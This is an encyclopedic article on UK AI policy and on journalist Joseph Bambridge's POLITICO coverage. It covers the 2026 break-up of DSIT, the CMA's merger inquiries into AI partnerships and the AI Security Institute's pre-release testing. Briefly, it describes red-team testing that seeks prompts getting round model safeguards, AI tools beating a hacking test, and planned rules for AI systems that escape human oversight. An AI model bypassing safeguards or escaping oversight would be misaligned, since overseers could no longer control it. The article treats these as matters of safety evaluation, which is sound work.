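# Joseph Bambridge's POLITICO reporting on UK AI policy and the AI Security Institute

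## Joseph Bambridge, POLITICO and the UK bodies that make AI policy

Joseph Bambridge is a journalist who has written about Britain's ambitions in artificial intelligence for POLITICO, a publisher of political and policy news. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the competition regulator monitors whether a few large technology companies are gaining too much control of the market. Ministers have promised a law for the most powerful models but put it off, while seeking investment in data centres. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and a day later the new government announced the end of the ministry that had run most of this work.

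### Career and confirmed bylines

Bambridge's job title, formal beat and earlier posts are all unconfirmed. Journa, a website that indexes articles from other outlets, lists one POLITICO piece under Bambridge's name, so the list of confirmed bylines is short:

- 12 November 2025: *Planning, power and politics threaten Britain's AI dreams* (2025), by Tom Bristow, Nicholas Earl and Joseph Bambridge, an article about data centres.

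One entry is a minimum and doesn't show how much Bambridge has written. It lists two co-authors and a subject. The three share credit and responsibility under a joint byline, which doesn't show who found what. The following account is based on official documents and other outlets, not on the text of that article or any other in POLITICO.

### POLITICO Europe and its paid service

POLITICO started in the United States in 2007 and launched its European venture in 2015. On the *Digital Media Partnership* page of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, the venture promises "focused, nonpartisan journalism" about who holds power in Europe. It had a little over 60 journalists at the time. By January 2024, POLITICO employed about 375 people in Europe, though by no means all of them were reporters.

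POLITICO Europe publishes on a free website, politico.eu, and in morning newsletters, the best known of which are Brussels Playbook and London Playbook. It also sells POLITICO Pro, a subscription service that provides daily newsletters, breaking-news alerts and longer analysis to organisations that need to follow policy as it happens. Pro best suits company public affairs teams and trade bodies concerned about a bill, for whom a week's warning of a delay may be worth the fee.

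POLITICO sells this service on British technology policy, among other subjects. Roush (2023) reported in *Manancourt to lead UK tech coverage for Politico* that Vincent Manancourt was moving back from Brussels to London to lead an expanded UK team. Politico Europe's job advertisement *Tech Reporter* (2025) sought someone to write for "a sophisticated audience of insiders" and work with colleagues in Washington, Brussels, Berlin, Paris and Silicon Valley.

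Much of the reporting is available only to subscribers, so a search of the open web finds only part of it. That part is probably unrepresentative, because a story with broad appeal is more likely to reach the free site than a note on the timing of a consultation.

The team also shares the beat, so a POLITICO story about UK AI policy is not necessarily by Bambridge. For example, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a scholarly history of British AI regulation, cites a 2023 POLITICO story by Emilio Casalicchio and Manancourt about China's place at Britain's AI summit.

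### What a news report is evidence of

The headline of that 2023 story ends with the words "UK says", which attribute the claim to the government. The story is good evidence that the government said it would not shut China out, but weaker evidence that it would keep to this. It does not show what the two reporters thought about inviting China.

A reporter who writes that a minister called AI a threat to national security is reporting the minister's view. The reporter may agree, think the minister is exaggerating, or have no view. Politico Europe's advertisement asked for "impartial" reporting, so its reporters are expected to keep their own opinions out of their articles. Even writing about AI safety every week is weak evidence of a reporter's views, because editors assign stories and subscribers pay for coverage of particular subjects.

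Even impartial reporting involves judgement in the choice of stories and words. The headline "Planning, power and politics threaten Britain's AI dreams", for example, reflects a judgement that Britain's AI plans are in trouble. That judgement is about whether Britain can build what its ministers have announced, and it may not be Bambridge's own, since three reporters share the byline and editors write the headlines at most newspapers. It doesn't show whether he thinks advanced AI is dangerous. A signed opinion piece or an interview could show that, but neither is confirmed.

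Writing about the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026 includes each kind of evidence. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet gives the official reason, that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", which is evidence of what ministers wanted people to believe about the decision. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done before September or October while officials found out whom they worked for. The consultant asked for anonymity, so readers have to take Ball's word for the remark. Ball's own judgement was that Burnham may have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody can get hold of it. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government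 think tank, went further and called the change "a mistake".

### Foundation models and frontier AI

Reporting on UK AI policy often uses the terms "foundation model" and "frontier AI", which are easy to confuse. A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The same model might power a chatbot, a coding tool and a bank's customer service line. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

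A foundation model remains one however old it gets, but a frontier model is defined by its rank among current models and soon loses that status. The AI Security Institute tested the skills a model needs for cyber attacks and found that two recent open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The two were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A law that named today's frontier models would therefore be out of date within the year, and an ability that only a few companies control in spring may be publicly available by autumn.

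The two terms are also associated with different concerns. Competition officials care about foundation models because many other products depend on them, whether or not a given model is the best available. Security officials watch frontier models because they expect new dangerous abilities to appear there first.

### DSIT, the CMA and AISI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DSIT in 2023 to give science and technology their own ministry. It wrote AI policy, housed the AI Security Institute and was responsible for preparing legislation. It had no general power to make an AI developer hand over a model or hold one back, which would have required an Act of Parliament. The obvious candidate was the frontier AI bill that Labour promised in 2024 for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it did not appear while DSIT existed. The last chance was the King's Speech of 13 May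 2026, which listed the government's planned laws. Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the bill was absent.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's competition and consumer regulator, with by far the strongest powers of the three. It can block mergers, and MPs on a House of Commons committee once opened a hearing by asking its officials about a Microsoft deal the CMA was trying to stop. It can also fine companies directly for breaking consumer law. The law firm Slaughter and May recorded the first such fine under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 in April 2026, in a case against two driving schools, AA and BSM.

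The same Act lets the CMA set rules of conduct for large digital firms that it has formally designated as having "strategic market status". *Digital overload* (2023), a paper on the bill, objected that the CMA would be able to prohibit or require many kinds of conduct at an early stage. The former justice secretary Robert Buckland wrote in it that regulation "must always involve accountability". Even these powers do not cover whether a model is safe. The CMA would have no grounds to act against a developer that sold a hazardous model in a competitive market and treated its customers fairly.

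The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has technical expertise but almost no power to compel companies to cooperate. It is a research organisation inside government, with more than 100 technical staff, large computing resources and what it calls "priority access to top models". The companies grant that access voluntarily. This matters most for pre-deployment testing, in which AISI examines a model before its developer releases it, because no law specifically requires developers to take part. AISI relies instead on promises that companies could withdraw. In the DSIT press release on the new name, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would "continue to work closely" with the institute.

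In October 2025 a peer asked in the House of Lords whether the government planned to give AISI "binding regulatory functions". In her reply, published on Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) page, government whip Baroness Lloyd of Effra described AISI as committed to scientific research into cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The frontier AI bill would have changed this by obliging companies to give AISI their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

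### From Starmer to Burnham

On the day he became prime minister, Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, who had been the junior minister for AI under Starmer. The law firm Akin Gump wrote about the promotion under the title *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Narayan more modestly as a minister of state who "will attend Cabinet", a rank below full membership. He holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

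The announcement about DSIT came on 21 July. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) highlighted the transfer of AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. The government divided the old department's work as follows.

| Responsibility | Home since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office |
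| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, sits in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ball, citing Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, said the business department was responsible for AI adoption and preparedness and for frontier and emerging technologies, while the government's AI incubator was under the culture department. Ball also placed AISI in the new Number 10 unit, but the official fact sheet lists it under the Cabinet Office. The difference may be slight, because the new office houses both Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

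Dunlop objects to the changes because AI touches everything, and DSIT could at least consider it alongside digital government and other new technologies. Narayan now answers to two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service. Reorganisations are also expensive, and Dunlop put the possible cost, including lost productivity, at hundreds of millions of pounds. But Dunlop conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to exert influence across government, and Ball quoted Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the same think tank, complaining of low morale and "perpetual restructuring" there. The coordination argument seems stronger than the cost argument, since it would hold even if the move went smoothly.

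AISI has moved closer to the prime minister, but the fact sheet lists no new powers for it.

DSIT was still the ministry for AI when Bambridge's confirmed article came out in November 2025. AISI's home page has described the institute as part of DSIT, which is no longer correct. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who announced AISI's new name, and his successor, Liz Kendall, both left the government in July 2026.

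## The competition regulator's review of AI models, partnerships and hires

The CMA opened a review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The review began as a study with no legal force, and the concerns it raised carried over into five merger inquiries. The CMA did not block or change a deal in any of them. No article confirmed to be by Bambridge covers any of these steps.

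### From a neutral study to a warning

The CMA launched its review with *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which set out three themes: the barriers facing companies that want to build models, the effect of models on other markets such as search and office software, and risks to consumers, including false or misleading output. The review left out jobs, copyright and privacy, as well as artificial general intelligence and AI alignment except where they related to consumer protection. The CMA reasoned that other authorities were better placed to handle these subjects.

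The first report came out on 18 September 2023, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The CMA's plans to mitigate a "winner takes all dynamic"* (2024). It proposed seven principles for the market, as another firm, Burness Paull, noted at the time. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will Big Tech dominate AI?* described the report as largely neutral about where the market might end up.

The CMA was no longer neutral by 11 April 2024, when it wrote in its update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), that the sector was "developing in ways that risk negative market outcomes". It was worried about the companies behind the models, not a shortage of models. Developers had released more than 120 since the first report, which brought the known total above 330.

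### The supply chain and three risks

The CMA's merger decision *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) divides the AI supply chain into four levels. The top level consists of computing power, data and expert staff. Developers use these inputs to train a model at the second level and release it at the third, either openly for anybody to download or through a paid connection to their own servers. At the bottom level, businesses build the model into applications such as chatbots and office software.

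A few companies work at several levels at once. Google develops AI chips, rents out computing power, trains its own models and puts them into its search engine and office products. The update paper named three risks that follow from this.

The first concern is that a company that controls chips, data or staff could keep them from rivals to protect its own models or an older business that AI threatens. Most developers rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also build competing models. Staff are also scarce, and the CMA cited press reports that OpenAI had offered researchers at Google up to $10 million a year.

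Another risk is that customers may never try a better assistant from a smaller company, because people tend to use the AI that comes with the software they already have. Microsoft was adding its Copilot assistant to Windows, Office and Bing, which the CMA accepted can be convenient and efficient. A popular product can also extend its lead, since it collects data that helps to improve the model behind it.

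Partnerships were the remaining worry, because they can extend power from one level to another without an acquisition. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. The figure shows how interconnected the industry had become, but it's a poor measure of harm because it counts a small distribution deal the same as an investment of several billion dollars. The CMA said it would be more concerned if a partner already controlled an important input or a route to customers, the models were highly capable, or one side gained influence over what the other developed.

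### The six principles

The update paper reduced the seven proposed principles to six:

- **Access:** developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restrictions.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains different kinds of model, including open-source ones, and different business models.
- **Choice:** customers can decide how to use models and can switch between them without being locked in.
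- **Fair dealing:** companies do not use bundling, or favour their own products, to keep better ones out.
- **Transparency:** consumers and businesses have enough information about the benefits and risks of AI products.
- **Accountability:** every company in the chain takes responsibility for what it controls.

None of these is binding, and the CMA could only "urge" companies to follow them. To act against a partnership, it needed an existing legal power, and the obvious one was merger control.

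### How merger law reaches a partnership

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if it creates a relevant merger situation under the Enterprise Act 2002. Two enterprises must "cease to be distinct", meaning they come under common ownership or control. The deal must also be large enough. When the CMA took up the AI cases, either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA has four months from when a completed deal becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, although it can extend this in some circumstances.

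A company can control another without owning a majority of its shares. The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy, including its strategy and how it pursues its goals. The next level is de facto control, where the acquirer can determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. A company that moves up a level can create a new merger situation even if the CMA never reviewed the earlier one.

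Influence over a company usually comes from votes or board seats. The law firm Weil observed that the AI inquiries let the CMA consider whether a contract could confer it instead. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA said that an agreement to supply computing power or distribute models can confer influence if the developer comes to depend on it. Exclusivity would be a sign of such influence, as would terms that limit how the developer sells its own technology.

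The five cases came out as follows.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Not a relevant merger situation | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | A merger, cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not a relevant merger situation | Turnover and market share too small |
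| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Not a relevant merger situation | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Not a relevant merger situation | No move from influence to control |

### Mistral and Anthropic

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer, was the easy case. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that could convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and it had no board seat. Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and also sold its models through Amazon and others. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) lists the launch of the formal inquiry on 16 May 2024 and the decision a day later. The work took longer than those dates suggest, because the CMA gathers evidence before opening a formal inquiry and had asked for comments on 24 April.

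Amazon's deal with Anthropic was much larger. Amazon invested $4 billion in two stages, through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, and its cloud division became Anthropic's main provider. Amazon also gained the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA wrote in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that such rights could contribute to material influence, but it never decided whether they did. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no category in which the two companies together supplied 25% of the market.

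The formal inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, which opened on 8 August according to PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI*, ended without a finding on competition. A headline saying Amazon was "cleared" would therefore overstate the outcome, and the PYMNTS title is wrong to say the regulator decided the partnership won't lessen competition.

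Anthropic had also taken money from Google's parent company, Alphabet. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) dates the launch to 24 October and the decision to 19 November. This time the CMA did reach a view on influence. Silicon Republic reported that it reviewed internal documents from both companies and found no evidence that Google could materially influence Anthropic. The East Anglian Daily Times noted that Anthropic's turnover was again too low.

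### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's ties with OpenAI were far closer. It had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and was for years its only supplier of computing power. A crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 prompted the inquiry. The board of OpenAI's parent non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft said it would hire him, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and four days after the dismissal OpenAI announced his return. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft's part in these events showed that it now controlled OpenAI.

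In its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA requested comments on 8 December 2023 and issued a decision on 5 March 2025, almost 15 months later. The partnership kept changing in the meantime. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit and gave it up in July 2024. In January 2025 it loosened its exclusive right to supply computing power, which allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a $100 billion data centre venture with other partners.

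OpenAI also changed its account. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it, but later described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these levers. The published version leaves out the details.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

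It could not examine the original investment either, because the time limit had passed. Officials had decided not to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. They decided the same in February 2023, after Microsoft sent them a briefing note, because the company's influence over OpenAI did not seem to have grown. This leaves a gap in the law, because a large company can gain influence over a small laboratory before anybody thinks it worth investigating, and may then keep that influence as the laboratory becomes important, provided it stops short of control.

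### Microsoft and Inflection: when a hired team is a merger

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded the start-up Inflection AI in March 2022. It built its own models and a chatbot called Pi, which it promoted as emotionally intelligent. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues. The CMA later found that almost the whole team had gone.

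This was an acqui-hire, in which Microsoft took on most of Inflection's staff and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property without buying the company. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, increased Inflection's line of credit and lent back some of the former staff to help during the transition. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive and turned towards business customers.

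The CMA asked for comments on 24 April, opened its formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The legal difficulty was whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which the Act defines as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015, in a case about the ferry company SeaFrance, that buying "bare assets" does not count. A company that only buys equipment or recruits staff, as it could on the open market, has not acquired an enterprise.

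Microsoft argued that it had done just that. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, that no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. It also said that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology and could license it to anyone. Microsoft said it wanted the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued, and that it had no interest in a second chatbot.

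The CMA looked at the substance of the arrangement rather than its legal form. Microsoft would not have made the job offers without the waiver, so the hires were connected. AI products can also become obsolete quickly unless people with the right expertise keep developing them, so the team was central to the business. If Microsoft had hired the same number of engineers one by one from different companies, it would not have gained a group with shared projects, priorities and ways of working. The former Inflection staff continued to develop consumer AI at Microsoft.

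From this the CMA drew the general principle that acquiring a team with relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may count as a merger. It had also looked at computing clusters that Microsoft gained through the deal, but said it did not need them to reach its conclusion.

Inflection's turnover was too low to qualify the deal for review, so the CMA used share of supply instead, measured by visits to chatbot websites in the UK in February 2024. Microsoft objected that employees have no market share. The CMA attributed visits to Pi, Inflection's chatbot, to the team that had built it, and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. That gave a combined share of 60–70%, of which Pi contributed no more than 5%. The law gives the CMA wide discretion over how it measures these shares, but the case probably depended on counting ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not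 regard as a Microsoft product.

The competition analysis showed that the deal removed a competitor that had put little pressure on its rivals. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them. Rivals did not see its emotional intelligence as a threat, and the CMA thought they could copy its features if customers came to value them. None of the potential business customers the CMA heard from preferred Inflection's models to more established ones.

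The decision sets a strong precedent on jurisdiction but provides almost no guidance on harm. The CMA relied on the movement of almost an entire team and the arrangements around it, so the decision doesn't turn ordinary recruitment into a merger. It also leaves open how many people have to move, and hiring half a team without a licence or a waiver would be a much harder case.

The European Commission also thought Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI staff amounted to a merger, but took no decision after seven member states withdrew their requests for a review, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds*. Germany's competition authority announced in November 2024 that taking over employees may fall under merger control, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025). Microsoft still maintained that hiring talent "promotes competition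 and should not be treated as a merger".

### Whether partnerships help challengers

In reply to the CMA's concerns, the companies argue that partnerships create competitors. A new developer needs enormous amounts of computing power long before it makes a profit, and few investors other than the big technology companies can supply it. Amazon said after its case that its investment was helping "to spur entry and competition", as Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic* reported. Microsoft told Fortune (2024) much the same after the Mistral decision. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but the CMA also accepted that such deals may be essential to the success of independent developers.

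The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, warned that intervention in hiring would discourage companies from competing for talent. The concern has some merit, because a start-up's founders and investors may be more willing to take a risk if they know that a large company can take on the team when the business fails.

ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, argued in a submission to the CMA that regulators should act early. It said they could have prevented Google's dominance in search, which the US government was trying to undo in court at great expense, by stopping acquisitions and restrictive deals at the start. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, made the related argument in an April 2024 speech that open markets allow start-ups to upend today's large digital companies.

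The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the partnership. If Anthropic could have raised similar sums from investors who did not sell cloud services, the partnership's benefits look smaller and its risks matter more. If it could not, blocking the partnership might have left one fewer competitor. The CMA's decisions do not settle this, because most of them addressed only whether it had jurisdiction.

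The claim that heavy review deters investment is easier to check, at least for the biggest companies. Regulatory uncertainty did not deter the investors in OpenAI, including Microsoft, from putting in $6.6 billion in October 2024, when the CMA's inquiry was ten months old. It may matter more for a small British start-up that cannot afford a year of legal fees, and a long inquiry that ends with the CMA finding it has no jurisdiction brings expense and little benefit.

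### A new chair, a growth mandate and new powers

In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, on an interim basis. They wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. In May 2025 they issued a "strategic steer" that asked the CMA to support growth and investment. The steer is not binding, and the CMA remains independent in individual cases, but it is likely to follow the steer after its chair lost his job over the government's priorities. Ministers also planned to legislate to curb the CMA's merger powers, as Weil noted.

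This pressure probably doesn't explain why the AI inquiries ended, since four of the five cases, including Amazon's, were over before Gurr arrived. Only the OpenAI decision came afterwards, and the CMA attributed it to OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft.

While ministers were urging restraint, the CMA was gaining powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since January 2025, it has been able to review a deal if one party has a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, as long as the other has a link to the UK. The two no longer need to sell the same thing. This makes it easier for the CMA to review a large company's investment in a small AI developer, although it must still show that the company has at least material influence over the developer. The Act also raised the ordinary turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million, which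 takes some smaller deals out of review.

The Act's conduct rules for companies with strategic market status apply whether or not there is a merger. To designate a company, the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The designation lasts five years, and the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The EU's Digital Markets Act instead applies a standard list of obligations to every company it covers.

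The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms later that month. Those designations run until 2030, and in late 2026 they are the CMA's most direct power over how AI reaches British users. The search designation covers the AI summaries that Google shows with its results, but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of the summaries.

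## The AI Security Institute and the delayed frontier AI bill

AISI, which examines AI models rather than the market for them, began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, soon became its chair. That November Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute and hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The agreement had no legal force, but it gave Britain a head start. By October 2026 Bloomberg considered AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

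### How AISI tests a model

AISI described four ways of testing a model in 2024. The quickest is an automated set of questions that shows whether the model has a dangerous skill. Specialists also search by hand for requests that get round its safeguards. AISI compares what people can do with the model to what they can do with an ordinary internet search, to find out whether the model would help a real wrongdoer. Staff can also give the model software tools and a long task to do by itself, such as breaking into a practice network.

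AISI passes its findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix a weakness and whether to release the model at all.

Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it like any other customer, and it can download an open-weight model without permission, but by then criminals can get the model too. Developers can also give AISI access to versions with the safeguards switched off, which lets it test what a model could do if somebody bypassed them. How early and how closely AISI can examine a closed model therefore depends on the developer's goodwill.

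Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that two OpenAI tools beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. The test is now of little use for measuring further improvement, so AISI will need a harder one. The result is weaker evidence of what the tools could do in a real attack, because a real target may have staff who notice an intruder and respond.

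### The new name and the Paris declaration

Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name would reflect a focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

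On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. The Sovereign AI unit, a separate part of government, had negotiated it, and ministers hoped for similar deals with other companies. The agreement put ministers in an awkward position because they were courting Anthropic for economic growth while AISI was supposed to look for faults in its models.

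Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris AI Action Summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported, including France, China and India. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

Critics complained that the new name came with a narrower remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected that the government had cut bias from AISI's work. Kyle said the work "won't change". The official remit did narrow. The government's 2023 paper introducing the institute had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, but the government now said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The effect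 on daily work may have been small, because Hogarth said the institute had concentrated on security "from the start".

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that DSIT was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, "open or closed". He did not limit the institute to threats from criminals and hostile states. Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore them.

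### A bill that kept moving

Labour promised binding rules for the leading AI developers in its 2024 election manifesto. In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Ministers planned a short bill centred on compulsory testing by AISI, and Kyle said in November 2024 that it would make the voluntary agreements legally binding.

Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. The Guardian first reported the delay on 24 February 2025, the same day as Kyle's letter to Onwurah, which does not mention legislation. Labour sources told the newspaper that the bill would not appear before the summer. They said ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The sources were anonymous, so their account is weaker evidence of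 motive than a minister's statement would be, but it fits with Britain and the United States both refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration a fortnight earlier.

In June 2025, the Guardian again broke the news, reporting that the bill would be delayed by at least another year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Peers had spent months fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and a wider bill offered a way to settle that dispute. It also tied what had been a short bill affecting a few companies to one of the most contentious questions in AI policy.

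Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. There was still no bill when she gave evidence to MPs that December, a year after the original target. Jones noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one either.

Burnham's ministers have been more open about their reasons. At Labour's 2026 conference, Kanishka Narayan told the Politico Pub that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

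John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but it can train lawfully if it has licences or uses its own material. Narayan's argument also has little bearing on the bill's main purpose, because AISI mostly wants to see models that American companies have trained elsewhere, and British copyright law does little to control those. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

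Some parliamentarians wanted to go much further than the lost bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach.

### Lost access in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its new model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI for testing, which showed how easily the institute could lose access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) described in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

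Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September. Two days later POLITICO reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, credits the story to POLITICO without naming a reporter, so there is no basis for attributing it to Bambridge.

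A senior US official told POLITICO that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The policy had not previously kept AISI out of Anthropic's pre-release tests, so either it was newer than the official suggested or the companies had begun to apply it more strictly.

AISI got its access back within weeks. Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute would continue testing the most powerful models before release, and said the UK had worked closely with the US to arrange this. The Telegraph, which first reported the reversal, said Narayan had lobbied for it. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

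AISI therefore depends on the US government as well as the developers. A company willing to cooperate with British testers may still hold back a model because its own government asks it to.

### The October measures and Jade Leung's new role

The government said in the same announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that AISI was evaluating the latest models. It also said that two pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and that the programme would expand. Officials would look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision and could cause damage faster than existing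 emergency plans allow for.

Most of this was preparation. The government said it would "explore" amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover systems that escape human oversight. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no general power to stop them.

AISI was also losing a full-time leader, Jade Leung, who had helped to set it up. At the end of September she stepped back as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed this to personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government had not named a new prime ministerial adviser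 when it announced the change, so Burnham faced the dispute over access while that post was in transition.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) became public the next day, after Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

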